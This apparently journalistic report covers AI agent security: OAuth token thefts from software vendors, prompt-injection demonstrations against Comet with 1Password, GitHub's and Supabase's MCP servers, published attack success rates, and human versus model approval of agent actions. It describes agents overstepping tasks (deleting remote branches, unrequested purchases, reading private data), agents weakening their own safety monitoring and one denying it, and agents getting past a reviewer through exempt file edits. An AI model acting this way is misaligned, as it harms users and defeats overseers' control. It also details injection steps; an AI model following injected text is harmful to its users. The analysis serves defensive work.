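In a similar theft that autumn, attackers took tokens for more than 200 organizations from Gainsight, another software vendor. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, which sells tools for monitoring OAuth grants, says in The Hacker News that the Drift, Gainsight and Context.ai cases follow one pattern, in which attackers break into a small vendor and use its tokens to enter its customers' systems. He says these attacks needed no new AI technique, but that AI agents make the problem worse because young companies with immature security now hold many broad grants.

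### How the usual safeguards would have done

The verdicts below are inferences from incomplete accounts, apart from the revocation of Drift's tokens, which did happen.

| Safeguard | Vercel and Context.ai | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Audience binding | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow scopes | A smaller breach, and possibly none at Vercel | A smaller theft, if Drift could have worked without reading every support case |
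| Short-lived access tokens | Little effect if the thief had a refresh token | Little effect, since an export could take minutes |
| Tokens tied to a key (DPoP) | Would have stopped it if the thief couldn't copy or use the key | The same |
| Administrator approval | Would probably have stopped it | No effect where the company had chosen Drift |
| Central revocation | Might have stopped it in March | Ended the access after about 12 days |

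**Audience binding** would not have stopped the thieves, because they used Google tokens at Google and Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. It protects against a dishonest service, but the thieves had compromised the client, which holds a correctly bound token for each service it connects to, so they could take all of those tokens.

**Narrow scopes** would have reduced the damage. If the Context.ai token had covered only a few chosen documents, its thief couldn't have searched the employee's mail. It's unclear whether that would have kept the attacker out of Vercel, because some steps of the attack are undisclosed. The email part of the Drift theft is better evidence, because the thief could read only the email accounts specifically linked to Drift.

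A scope limits which data a token can reach, but not what someone can do with the data afterwards. Cloudflare's support cases contained working API tokens, so anyone with permission to read the cases could also obtain credentials for customers' Cloudflare accounts. Even a careful administrator could not have seen this from the list of scopes. An agent that reads mail or chat history is likely to find credentials there too.

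Short-lived access tokens help when somebody finds an old one in a log. They help much less against a thief who has a refresh token and the credentials the vendor uses to prove its identity, because the thief can keep requesting new access tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both access and refresh tokens for Drift. Arcade, another company that sells agent software, says Context.ai stored long-lived refresh tokens for many users together. Even without a refresh token, an access token that lasts an hour can give a thief enough time to steal data, since the final export from Cloudflare took just over three minutes.

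Replacing the refresh token at every use can reveal a theft, and MCP's rules require it for clients that can't keep a secret. If the thief and the real application both use the same token, the authorization server receives it twice and can cancel the grant. But this works only if the real application keeps using its tokens after the theft. Once Context.ai had shut down its office suite, the suite would no longer have used its tokens, so a thief holding them could have kept using them without being detected this way.

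Letting unused grants lapse would help more. Under the seven-day policy that Hardt and colleagues give as an example, if an employee tried an office suite once and forgot about it, the grant would have expired by the time a thief broke in a month later. The companies haven't said when the Vercel employee signed up or how often the employee used the suite.

### Tying a token to a key

A more direct remedy is to make a stolen token useless on its own. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out the standard way to do this for OAuth:

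1. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private key to itself.
2. When it requests an access token, it attaches a *proof*, a short message signed with the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. For each later request, the client sends the token with a new proof. The proof covers the address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
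4. The service checks the signature and the details, and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token. If anything doesn't match, it refuses.

A thief with only the token fails at step 4. Fett and colleagues also consider DPoP more practical than audience binding, which they say many organizations have found too cumbersome to deploy. Unlike audience binding, DPoP doesn't make a service check whether a token was meant for it, but it does stop a service that receives a token from using it elsewhere.

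In both breaches the tokens were on a vendor's servers. If the private key had been stored there too, as an ordinary file, the intruder could have copied it as well, and DPoP would not have helped. Hardware or a separate key service can sign proofs without releasing the key. With either, an intruder could still have requested signatures while inside the vendor's systems, but not after losing access. At Context.ai, the March shutdown would then have ended the thief's use of the tokens. Without this protection, the thief could copy the tokens and use them from anywhere.

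When a desktop application uses DPoP, the authorization server must tie its refresh token to the key too. The server doesn't do so for this sort of vendor, whose server-side application has its own credentials, because the application must already present those credentials to use the refresh token. Fett and colleagues prefer this arrangement because the application can change its credentials without losing its grants. But a thief who has both the refresh token and the credentials can obtain new access tokens tied to the thief's own key. The vendor therefore has to protect its credentials as carefully as the key.

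Google now supports DPoP for applications that connect to its accounts. Google's *Best Practices* strongly recommends it for applications that can't store a secret securely and for any that handle highly sensitive data. The second group would include an agent with access to a whole mailbox. Vendors can still leave DPoP out, since it is not required.

A cruder limit stopped the Drift thief at Okta, a Drift customer. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), someone tried to use a stolen token to reach its Salesforce data but failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from listed internet addresses. Okta sells security products, including support for DPoP, but it credits the Salesforce setting with stopping this attack.

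An address list suits hosted agents, which normally call from a fairly stable set of addresses, better than desktop agents, whose users move between networks. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) points out that both Drift and Gainsight had published their addresses before the attacks. Few companies used them. CyberScoop describes setting such limits as manual and often laborious, and it needs cooperation from every vendor involved. Many services don't offer the setting. Like DPoP, an address list doesn't stop an intruder who is working from inside the vendor's own systems.

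### Who could have refused, and who could have cancelled

Google lets a company's administrators restrict access to Workspace data to a list of trusted OAuth applications. If Vercel had used such a list and left the office suite off it, the employee could not have given the suite access, and Context.ai would not have held a Vercel token that could be stolen. Of all the safeguards, this would probably have been the easiest way to prevent the breach.

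Central approval would not have helped Cloudflare, which had itself chosen Drift and accepts responsibility for the choice. A central review, like an individual's approval, happens at a single point in time, so an administrator who reviewed Drift in 2024 could not have seen an intruder who arrived in 2025. Central approval therefore works much better against tools a company would never have chosen than against a good tool that is later compromised.

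Revoking an application's access can deal with a compromise that happens after approval, provided somebody knows there is a reason to revoke it. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. No customer had to act first, which mattered because many didn't know they had a problem. Cloudflare didn't hear about it until 23 August. But the cancellation came too late to prevent the theft of Cloudflare's data, which the thief had finished exporting on 17 August.

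Context.ai closed the servers without revoking the stolen tokens, which remained valid because Google, not Context.ai, decides whether to accept a Google token. Trend Micro dates the first use of the Vercel employee's token to March and the move into Vercel's systems to March or April. Revoking every token as soon as Context.ai found the intruder might therefore have prevented the move into Vercel's systems. Context.ai didn't know then that the intruder had taken tokens, but it was closing the product anyway, so revoking them all would have disrupted its users very little.

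Google removed Context.ai's Chrome extension from its store on 27 March, according to The Hacker News. The extension used a separate OAuth grant to read users' Google Drive files. Removing an extension from the store doesn't by itself cancel the access users have already given it.

Cancelling the original token also doesn't invalidate the credentials a thief finds by using it. Vercel couldn't revoke its customers' database passwords and API keys because other companies had issued them. One employee's careless approval of Context.ai therefore left customers to replace these credentials themselves, and Vercel warned that deleting the project or the account was not enough. Trend Micro adds that software already running on Vercel keeps using the old credentials until the customer deploys it again.

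### The same tokens in MCP

MCP's rules would not have prevented either breach. Model Context Protocol requires clients and servers to store tokens securely, and it acknowledges that requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate to the receiving service. But Context.ai and Salesloft presumably already meant to store their tokens securely, and a protocol can't be used to inspect a company's servers.

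A hosted AI application that connects each of its users to a dozen MCP servers holds a collection much like Drift's. If it has 10,000 users, an intruder could find:

`10,000 × 12 = 120,000 grants`

Audience binding offers little protection when a thief has stolen every token. An MCP proxy holds a similar collection of tokens. When an application keeps its tokens on each user's own computer, each copy is easier to break into, but the thief gets only one person's grants. Context.ai has since moved in this direction and now sells only a version that runs on its customers' own systems.

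Agents also give developers more reason to keep grants active. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July 2026 rules cover how clients can request refresh tokens for long tasks. Refresh tokens and the scopes that accumulate through step-up authorization make agents more reliable, but they also make a stolen grant more useful to an attacker.

The maintainers of Model Context Protocol have been slow to adopt DPoP but now seem serious about it. Their first roadmap for 2026 listed it among the proposals they would review as time allowed. In August they made finishing it and getting it widely used a priority, and conceded that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". By late November the protocol's index still listed no DPoP proposal as accepted or final.

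Getting servers to adopt the proposal will be harder than finishing it. Fett and colleagues expect that a service which doesn't know about DPoP will accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token and ignore the key. The client could still connect, but so could anyone who stole the token. Many of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested left out PKCE, a simpler check that MCP requires. Desktop clients could benefit sooner, because an authorization server can tie their refresh tokens to a key even if none of the MCP servers has changed. A stolen access token would still work, but only until it expired.

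## Can hostile content misuse access that was properly granted?

Tying a token to a key stops a thief who has copied only the token from using it. It doesn't help against prompt injection, because the approved agent has both the token and the key, so it still passes every check while following an attacker's instructions.

Researchers have shown this with browser agents and with MCP servers. The most fully documented case involves Perplexity's browser, Comet, and the 1Password extension.

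### A calendar invitation to Comet

On 3 March 2026, Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, disclosed two attacks on Comet. In both, the attacker sends a calendar invitation that contains hidden text for the agent. The user asks Comet to deal with the meeting and doesn't have to click anything else.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on the user's files. Any browser can open a file on the computer if the user enters its address. This is safe enough when only the user can do it, but Comet's agent could also open files whenever it judged that a task required it. In the demonstration, the agent looked through folders, opened a file of dummy passwords and sent the contents to the researchers' website by loading a page there. Comet warned the user only after sending the data in one version, and gave no warning in another version where the agent worked in the background.

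A companion report by Zenity Labs applies the same method to a password vault. 1Password and Perplexity announced a partnership in September 2025, and 1Password promised Comet users that "credentials stay private, even when engaging with AI features". In the setup Zenity tested, the 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. While unlocked, it automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website, where users can view their vaults. The agent could then open an entry, reveal the password and send it to the attacker.

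In a more damaging version, the agent changed the password of the 1Password account itself. It also collected the Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires along with the password on any new device. With both, an attacker could take over the account and everything in it. Meanwhile, Comet gave the user an ordinary reply about the meeting.

Zenity ran the file attack between two Google accounts of its own, and neither its reports nor 1Password's advisory mentions a real victim.

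### What the companies repaired

Zenity reported the file problem to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and issued a fix on 23 January 2026, but four days later Zenity found that a different form of file address got around it. Perplexity issued a second fix on 11 February. On 13 February, 114 days after its first report, Zenity confirmed that the second fix worked. The user can still open local files in Comet, but the browser's code stops the agent from opening them, whatever instructions a page contains.

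The vault problem, which Zenity reported to both companies on 3 November, got a less complete repair. 1Password had added a setting by December that turns off automatic sign-in to its website, and it published an advisory on 30 January. Perplexity's changes followed on 13 February. Most of the strongest protections were optional when Zenity published:

| Protection | What it would stop | On by default in March 2026? |
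|---|---|---|
| Comet's block on local files | The file attack | Yes |
| Comet's improved detection and stricter confirmations | Some attacks of either kind | Apparently |
| Blocking Comet's agent on 1Password's website | The whole vault attack | No |
| Turning off 1Password's automatic sign-in | The agent's way into a vault that isn't already open | No |
| Making 1Password ask before it fills in a login | The agent's use of saved passwords without the user | No |
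| A second factor on the 1Password account | The account takeover, but not the theft of single passwords | No |

Zenity Labs concluded that the two 1Password settings together would have prevented the vault attack. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* also distinguishes the automatic file block from settings the user has to find. People who hadn't heard of the research were the least likely to change those settings.

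### Three accounts of the cause

Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, said in the company's announcement (Zenity, 2026) that the problem "is not a bug" but "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". In his account, Comet worked as designed when it read the invitation, combined the stranger's text with the user's request and carried out the combined instructions.

In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) give 1Password's account of the problem, which they call an "ecosystem-level risk". They say nothing bypassed 1Password's security controls, because the agent did only what a signed-in user could do. They add that the extension fills in a login only on a matching website, handles one item at a time and has no command to export the vault. According to Zenity, 1Password said the root cause was the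 way Comet carries out tasks.

Most of what is known about Perplexity's view comes from Zenity. Perplexity rated the file problem critical and changed the browser's code, which suggests that it accepted responsibility for fixing at least that part.

Zenity has a commercial reason to call the flaw inherent, since companies have more reason to buy monitoring if they can't expect a fix. That is a reason to be careful with the word "inherent", but it doesn't cast much doubt on the demonstration, because 1Password's own advisory describes the same scenario and thanks the researchers. Perplexity's second fix ended the file attack without making the model any better at recognising a stranger's instructions. The agent's tendency to be steered by text may be inherent, but Perplexity chose how much the agent could reach once that happened.

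1Password's explanation is accurate but rather narrow. Its extension treated whatever was operating the browser as the user, which was reasonable when only a person could operate it. But by September 2025 1Password was promoting the extension for a browser that an agent could also operate, and automatic sign-in was 1Password's own default. The limits that Hall and Sen list also protect much less once the agent is inside the web vault, where it can open one entry after another or change the account's settings.

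### Whether Agentic Mode would stop the same attack

In July 2026, 1Password announced Agentic Mode, which hides its extension's interface while an agent controls the browser. Anthropic says the mode is on by default, which is an improvement on settings that users had to find for themselves.

Agentic Mode should block part of the attack. Comet's agent had the extension fill in the current account password in order to change it. In Agentic Mode, the agent would need the user's approval for that login.

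It is less clear whether Agentic Mode would keep the agent out of the web vault. Cohen and Culea write that the rest of the vault stays out of reach, which taken literally would include the website. But the agent in Zenity's demonstration got in through automatic sign-in, without clicking anything the extension displayed. 1Password explains in a separate advisory that automatic sign-in works through messages between its website and the unlocked extension. Hiding buttons wouldn't by itself stop those messages, and 1Password's description of Agentic Mode doesn't mention automatic sign-in. If the user had already signed in to the web vault in that browser, the agent might not need the extension at all.

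Comet may not trigger the mode. Cohen and Culea say the mode supports "compatible" agents, including some besides Claude, but they don't name Comet. A Comet user who wants to be sure should still turn off automatic sign-in and block the agent on 1Password's website.

### Broad tokens in GitHub and Supabase

The same thing can happen through a tool connection, without a browser session. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it with GitHub's official MCP server. The agent's token covered the user's public code project, where anyone can report a problem, and private projects that only the user could see. The researchers put hostile text in a problem report on the public project, then asked the agent to look through the open reports. The agent read the text, collected information from the private projects and published it in the public one.

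Audience binding didn't prevent this leak, just as it didn't prevent the Drift theft. A token limited to the public project would have prevented it, and GitHub lets users create such tokens. But someone who works on twenty projects may not want to create a token for each. Invariant suggested restricting the agent to one project per session. GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode, in which the server withholds text in public projects if its author isn't allowed to change the code. This removes most text from strangers, but a developer who wants help with strangers' problem reports needs the agent to read that text.

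General Analysis, another security company, published a similar demonstration against Supabase's MCP server in mid-2025. Its researchers built a customer support system on a Supabase database and submitted a support ticket containing hostile text. A developer then asked a coding assistant to show the latest tickets. The assistant's credential bypassed the database's row-by-row access rules. The assistant read a private table of access tokens and copied the contents into the ticket, where the supposed customer could see them.

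Supabase responded by recommending a read-only connection, limited to one project and kept away from live customer data. It also began surrounding query results with a warning to the model not to follow instructions inside them. The read-only connection is the stronger measure, since it would have stopped the assistant from writing to the ticket even if the model followed the hostile instructions, while the warning helps only if the model follows it. But a read-only connection wouldn't stop the assistant from leaking data through another tool, such as email.

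Both companies demonstrated these leaks on projects and databases they had set up for the purpose. The demonstrations show that an attack is possible and what it could reach, but not how often criminals try it or how many people have lost anything. The intruders who stole Drift's tokens did take data from real organizations, but they didn't need to manipulate a model to do it.

### How often the attacks succeed

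AI companies have started to publish how often prompt injection succeeds in their own tests. When Anthropic announced its browser extension in August 2025, it reported on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them.

Anthropic later repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.5 and an attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* rounds the last figure to 1% and describes the risk as meaningful and the problem as unsolved.

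By late July 2026, Anthropic had built a harder test of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model) gives these results for models using extended thinking:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
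| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |

Auto mode, which appears to be the automatic approval offered in Claude's browser extension, adds two safeguards to the model. Probes check what the model is about to read for hostile instructions, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions.

The older and newer figures don't show a trend, because the tests changed. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did worse in 2026 than Anthropic's 2025 model had, presumably because the attacks had improved. Neither column of percentages applies to every customer. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so nobody uses it without any safeguards. Someone who approves actions by hand has the probes but not the rest of auto mode, and Anthropic left that combination out of the browser test.

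In a separate test, where Claude operated a computer's screen directly, the probes alone reduced the attacks' success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios broken rose from seven to eight of 14. Auto mode cut the rate in the browser test almost 400-fold. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that much of auto mode's gain comes from the classifier, which judges what the agent is about to do.

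The zeros are impressive, though they leave room for a fair amount of risk. If 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, then no failures among them would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as:

`3 ÷ 129 ≈ 2.3% of scenarios`

Real pages aren't a random draw from Anthropic's test set, so the true rate could fall outside that limit.

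OpenAI's most comparable figures cover agents in general. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. On a test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That 8.5% isn't directly comparable to the 2.0% that Anthropic's system card gives Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts. Anthropic's version used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI's used 1,810. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both reports, scored 20.0% on one and 27.0% on the other. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested Claude without them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such rates describe attempts in a company's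 test environments, not the probability of a breach in actual use.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Even a low rate can add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

For a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, that gives:

`1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63`

So an attacker who fails 99 times out of 100 would still have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

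Anthropic's own results show that real attempts aren't independent. Opus 5's rate of 3.70% means about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, roughly 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 11 did. A few scenarios were quite easy to exploit, while in most of them all ten attempts failed.

An earlier Gray Swan test shows the same pattern over more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been about 38% and 99%. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly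 succeed, but the success rate after 200 was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Clustering therefore means that the simple formula overstates the chance of success for an attacker who keeps trying similar attacks. Other kinds of dependence can help the attacker, who may learn from failures and make the hundredth attempt much better than the first. Anthropic argues that its tests make this learning easier than it would be in practice, because a real attacker doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt.

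That seems right for an agent inside a company's own systems, but it is less convincing for a browser anyone can install. Zenity's researchers refined their text against their own copy of Comet until it worked reliably. They note that a real attacker could do the same and then need only one attempt on the victim. The victim would see none of the failed attempts, although the browser's maker might notice the unusual activity and step in.

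Users of the same product also share its weaknesses. Suppose 100,000 agents read the same hostile comment and the average success rate is 1%. If the outcomes were independent, about 1,000 users would be affected. If the comment either works on every copy of the model or on none, there is a 99% chance that nobody is affected and a 1% chance that everybody is. The average is 1,000 in both cases:

`100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000`

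A company that can withstand small, steady losses might not survive many losses at once. Actual losses probably fall somewhere between these two patterns, since users give their agents different tasks and have different pages open.

### An inherent flaw or a tolerable risk

Some argue that the flaw is inherent because a model receives the user's request and a stranger's text in the same stream, and nothing in the model reliably marks one as an order and the other as information. VPN Central's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* cites a 2025 version of this argument by the programmer Simon Willison, who strongly expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be fatally flawed unless developers could separate the two. OpenAI partly agreed in December 2025, saying such attacks were "unlikely to ever" be fully solved, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers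 discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*. The company still expected automated searches for attacks, further training and safeguards outside the model to reduce the danger.

Outside researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack AI agents. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers from early that year. In four of them, hostile text on one page could make the agent read data from another website, despite the same-origin policy. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, with Claude's browser extension among the targets. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested.

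Optimists can point to rapid improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but notes that this holds only with auto mode on. A model that rarely fails, with one filter on what it reads and another on what it does, may well be safer than many things people already accept online.

How much protection each extra layer adds depends on whether the layers fail independently. If two filters each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, together they let through one in a hundred. If both miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. Anthropic designed its probes and classifier to fail independently by having the probes inspect incoming text and the classifier inspect outgoing actions. The design is sensible and the browser results support it, but an attacker who knows about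 both defenses can look for text that gets past both.

A limit in ordinary code doesn't have this weakness. An agent that can't open local files won't leak them, even if the hostile text succeeds completely. Such limits have to be set correctly, as Perplexity's first fix showed, and they make the agent less convenient to use. They also help when no attacker is involved. In OpenAI's deliberately tricky workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra still leaked data at a rate of 4.5% with its usual confirmation rules in place.

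The two positions are closer than they sound, because one is mainly about whether a stranger can steer the agent and the other is about what happens once a stranger does. On present evidence, makers can make steering rare but can't promise to prevent it. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent can reach. A 1% failure rate might be acceptable for an agent signed in to a library account, where the worst outcome is a few unwanted reservations. The same rate would be reckless for an agent with access to an unlocked password vault, since one successful attack could open every other account the user has. By default, the 1Password extension gave Comet's agent that access once the user had installed and unlocked it.

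## Who should approve each action: a person, a model or a fixed rule?

Suppose the office manager at a small company authorizes an agent to read the invoice folder and send email from the office account. Months later, the manager asks it to send October's invoices to the company's accountant. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document doesn't have to include permission to send it to anyone. The manager's earlier approvals don't settle which invoices the agent may send outside the company or who may receive them.

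Even without an attacker, the agent might send the email to an accountant who left the company last year but is still in the address book, or attach the whole folder instead of sorting the files by month. An attacker could also write instructions into an invoice, telling the agent to copy everything to another address. To catch these problems, the manager or a second AI model could check the email before it goes out, or ordinary code could apply a rule written in advance.

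### Asking the manager

The manager may know things that nobody wrote down, such as which accountant the company now uses. If the approval prompt shows the recipient and the attachments, a mistake may be obvious. Some tools also let the user change an action before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), so the manager could correct the address instead of refusing the email. The manager is also responsible if the invoices reach the wrong person.

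Most of this advantage is lost if the approval prompt shows only that the agent is about to send an email. Surapani and colleagues propose that the prompt show the exact operation, the data's type and destination, and which earlier sources influenced the request. They propose using such prompts only for decisions that matter, because people who see too many start to approve them mechanically.

Good evidence suggests that people approve actions mechanically. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, so people seem to think harder about one plan than about the many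 small steps that follow.

Anthropic tested this more directly by paying 1,053 testers to do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Auto mode*, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

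Anthropic published these results while arguing for auto mode, and the testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. Some may have approved commands they would have refused at work. But the environment was equally harmless throughout each session, so it doesn't explain the decline. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the decline could also appear if testers who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

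Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. About half of the users of its command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python code to run lets the agent do nearly anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had turned prompts off. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it more carefully would not have helped much. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, although the script could contain anything.

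### When the agent oversteps by itself

Besides prompt injection, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two other reasons to check an agent's actions. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote server, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database.

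OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents later denied doing so. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation group METR, includes 25 cases that involved both overstepping and deception.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well ordinary people catch an agent doing more than its task requires. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, with no attacker involved. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank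 transactions.

Participants in one group approved or refused every action, and they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model allowed actions that looked safe and referred the rest to the participant, and 53.9% of the unrequested actions were blocked. The model had referred all seven unrequested actions, so any that went ahead in this group had been approved by a participant.

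Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the help. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody asked for it. Reading private messages is harder to excuse, but 43% of the second group approved it. The day was simulated, so participants might guard their own messages and money more carefully.

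### What a reviewing model can judge

An OAuth scope can allow an agent to send email, but it can't specify which email the user meant. A reviewing model can compare each action with the user's words. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" when several jobs are running on a shared computer, and the agent tries to delete the one with the most similar name. The agent's credentials allow this, but auto mode should block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

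Auto mode doesn't review everything. Reading files and editing them inside the current project go ahead without review, on the reasoning that developers can see and undo such edits. For most other actions, the review works like this:

1. A reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the one it now proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and also removes whatever the agent has read.
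2. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The second look in step 3 prevents most needless blocks, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two checks together blocked 0.4%. In a set of real oversteps, the share that got through rose from 6.6% with the quick check alone to 17% with both.

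This kind of reviewer would probably stop the agent from copying the invoices to an address planted in one of them. It never sees the planted text, but it can see that the manager didn't ask for a second recipient. The case of the former accountant is harder because the reviewer can't see the address book, so it can't tell whether the agent chose the current entry, chose an old one, or made up an address. Anthropic accepts this weakness to keep hostile text away from the reviewer.

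Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode missed and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

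### Misses and false alarms

The reviewer's error rate depends heavily on what it has to judge. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode, using tasks deliberately unclear about how far the agent should go.

| Test | Actions | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' ordinary work | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
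| Real oversteps at Anthropic | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the reviewer saw | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions that changed something | 253 | 81.0% | Not reported |

Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, because their tasks were much harder. Everyday requests are probably clearer on average than the ones they tested, but vague requests are still fairly common, and a second opinion is most useful for those. Anthropic's 17% also comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

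Some of the misses happened because edits to project files were exempt from review. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, agents got the same effect by editing the underlying files. More than a third of the actions in the test got past the reviewer this way. A developer who notices a file edit may be able to undo it easily, but nobody can recall an invoice after a stranger has opened it.

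Anthropic has changed auto mode since Ji and colleagues published their paper in April 2026. The safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks designing attacks against it, and Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code project is public. The reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also did better on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Neither company has said how the new version does on Ji and colleagues' unclear tasks.

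Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that the main risks are far lower with auto mode than with "the average human reviewer". But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does check every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

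### A check outside the model

Surapani and colleagues don't want the final decision to rest on a model at all. In their view a model's choice of action is only a proposal, and a separate control must check each proposal before it takes effect. They give several reasons:

- Training makes a model likely to obey a limit but can't guarantee it, and nobody can verify in advance how it will respond to every possible hostile text.
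- A model's own restraint leaves no record showing which rule permitted an action.
- Developers train agents on measurable goals that only approximate what people want. An agent may learn to meet the goal in a way its user would reject, so the limit should sit outside the part that training changes.

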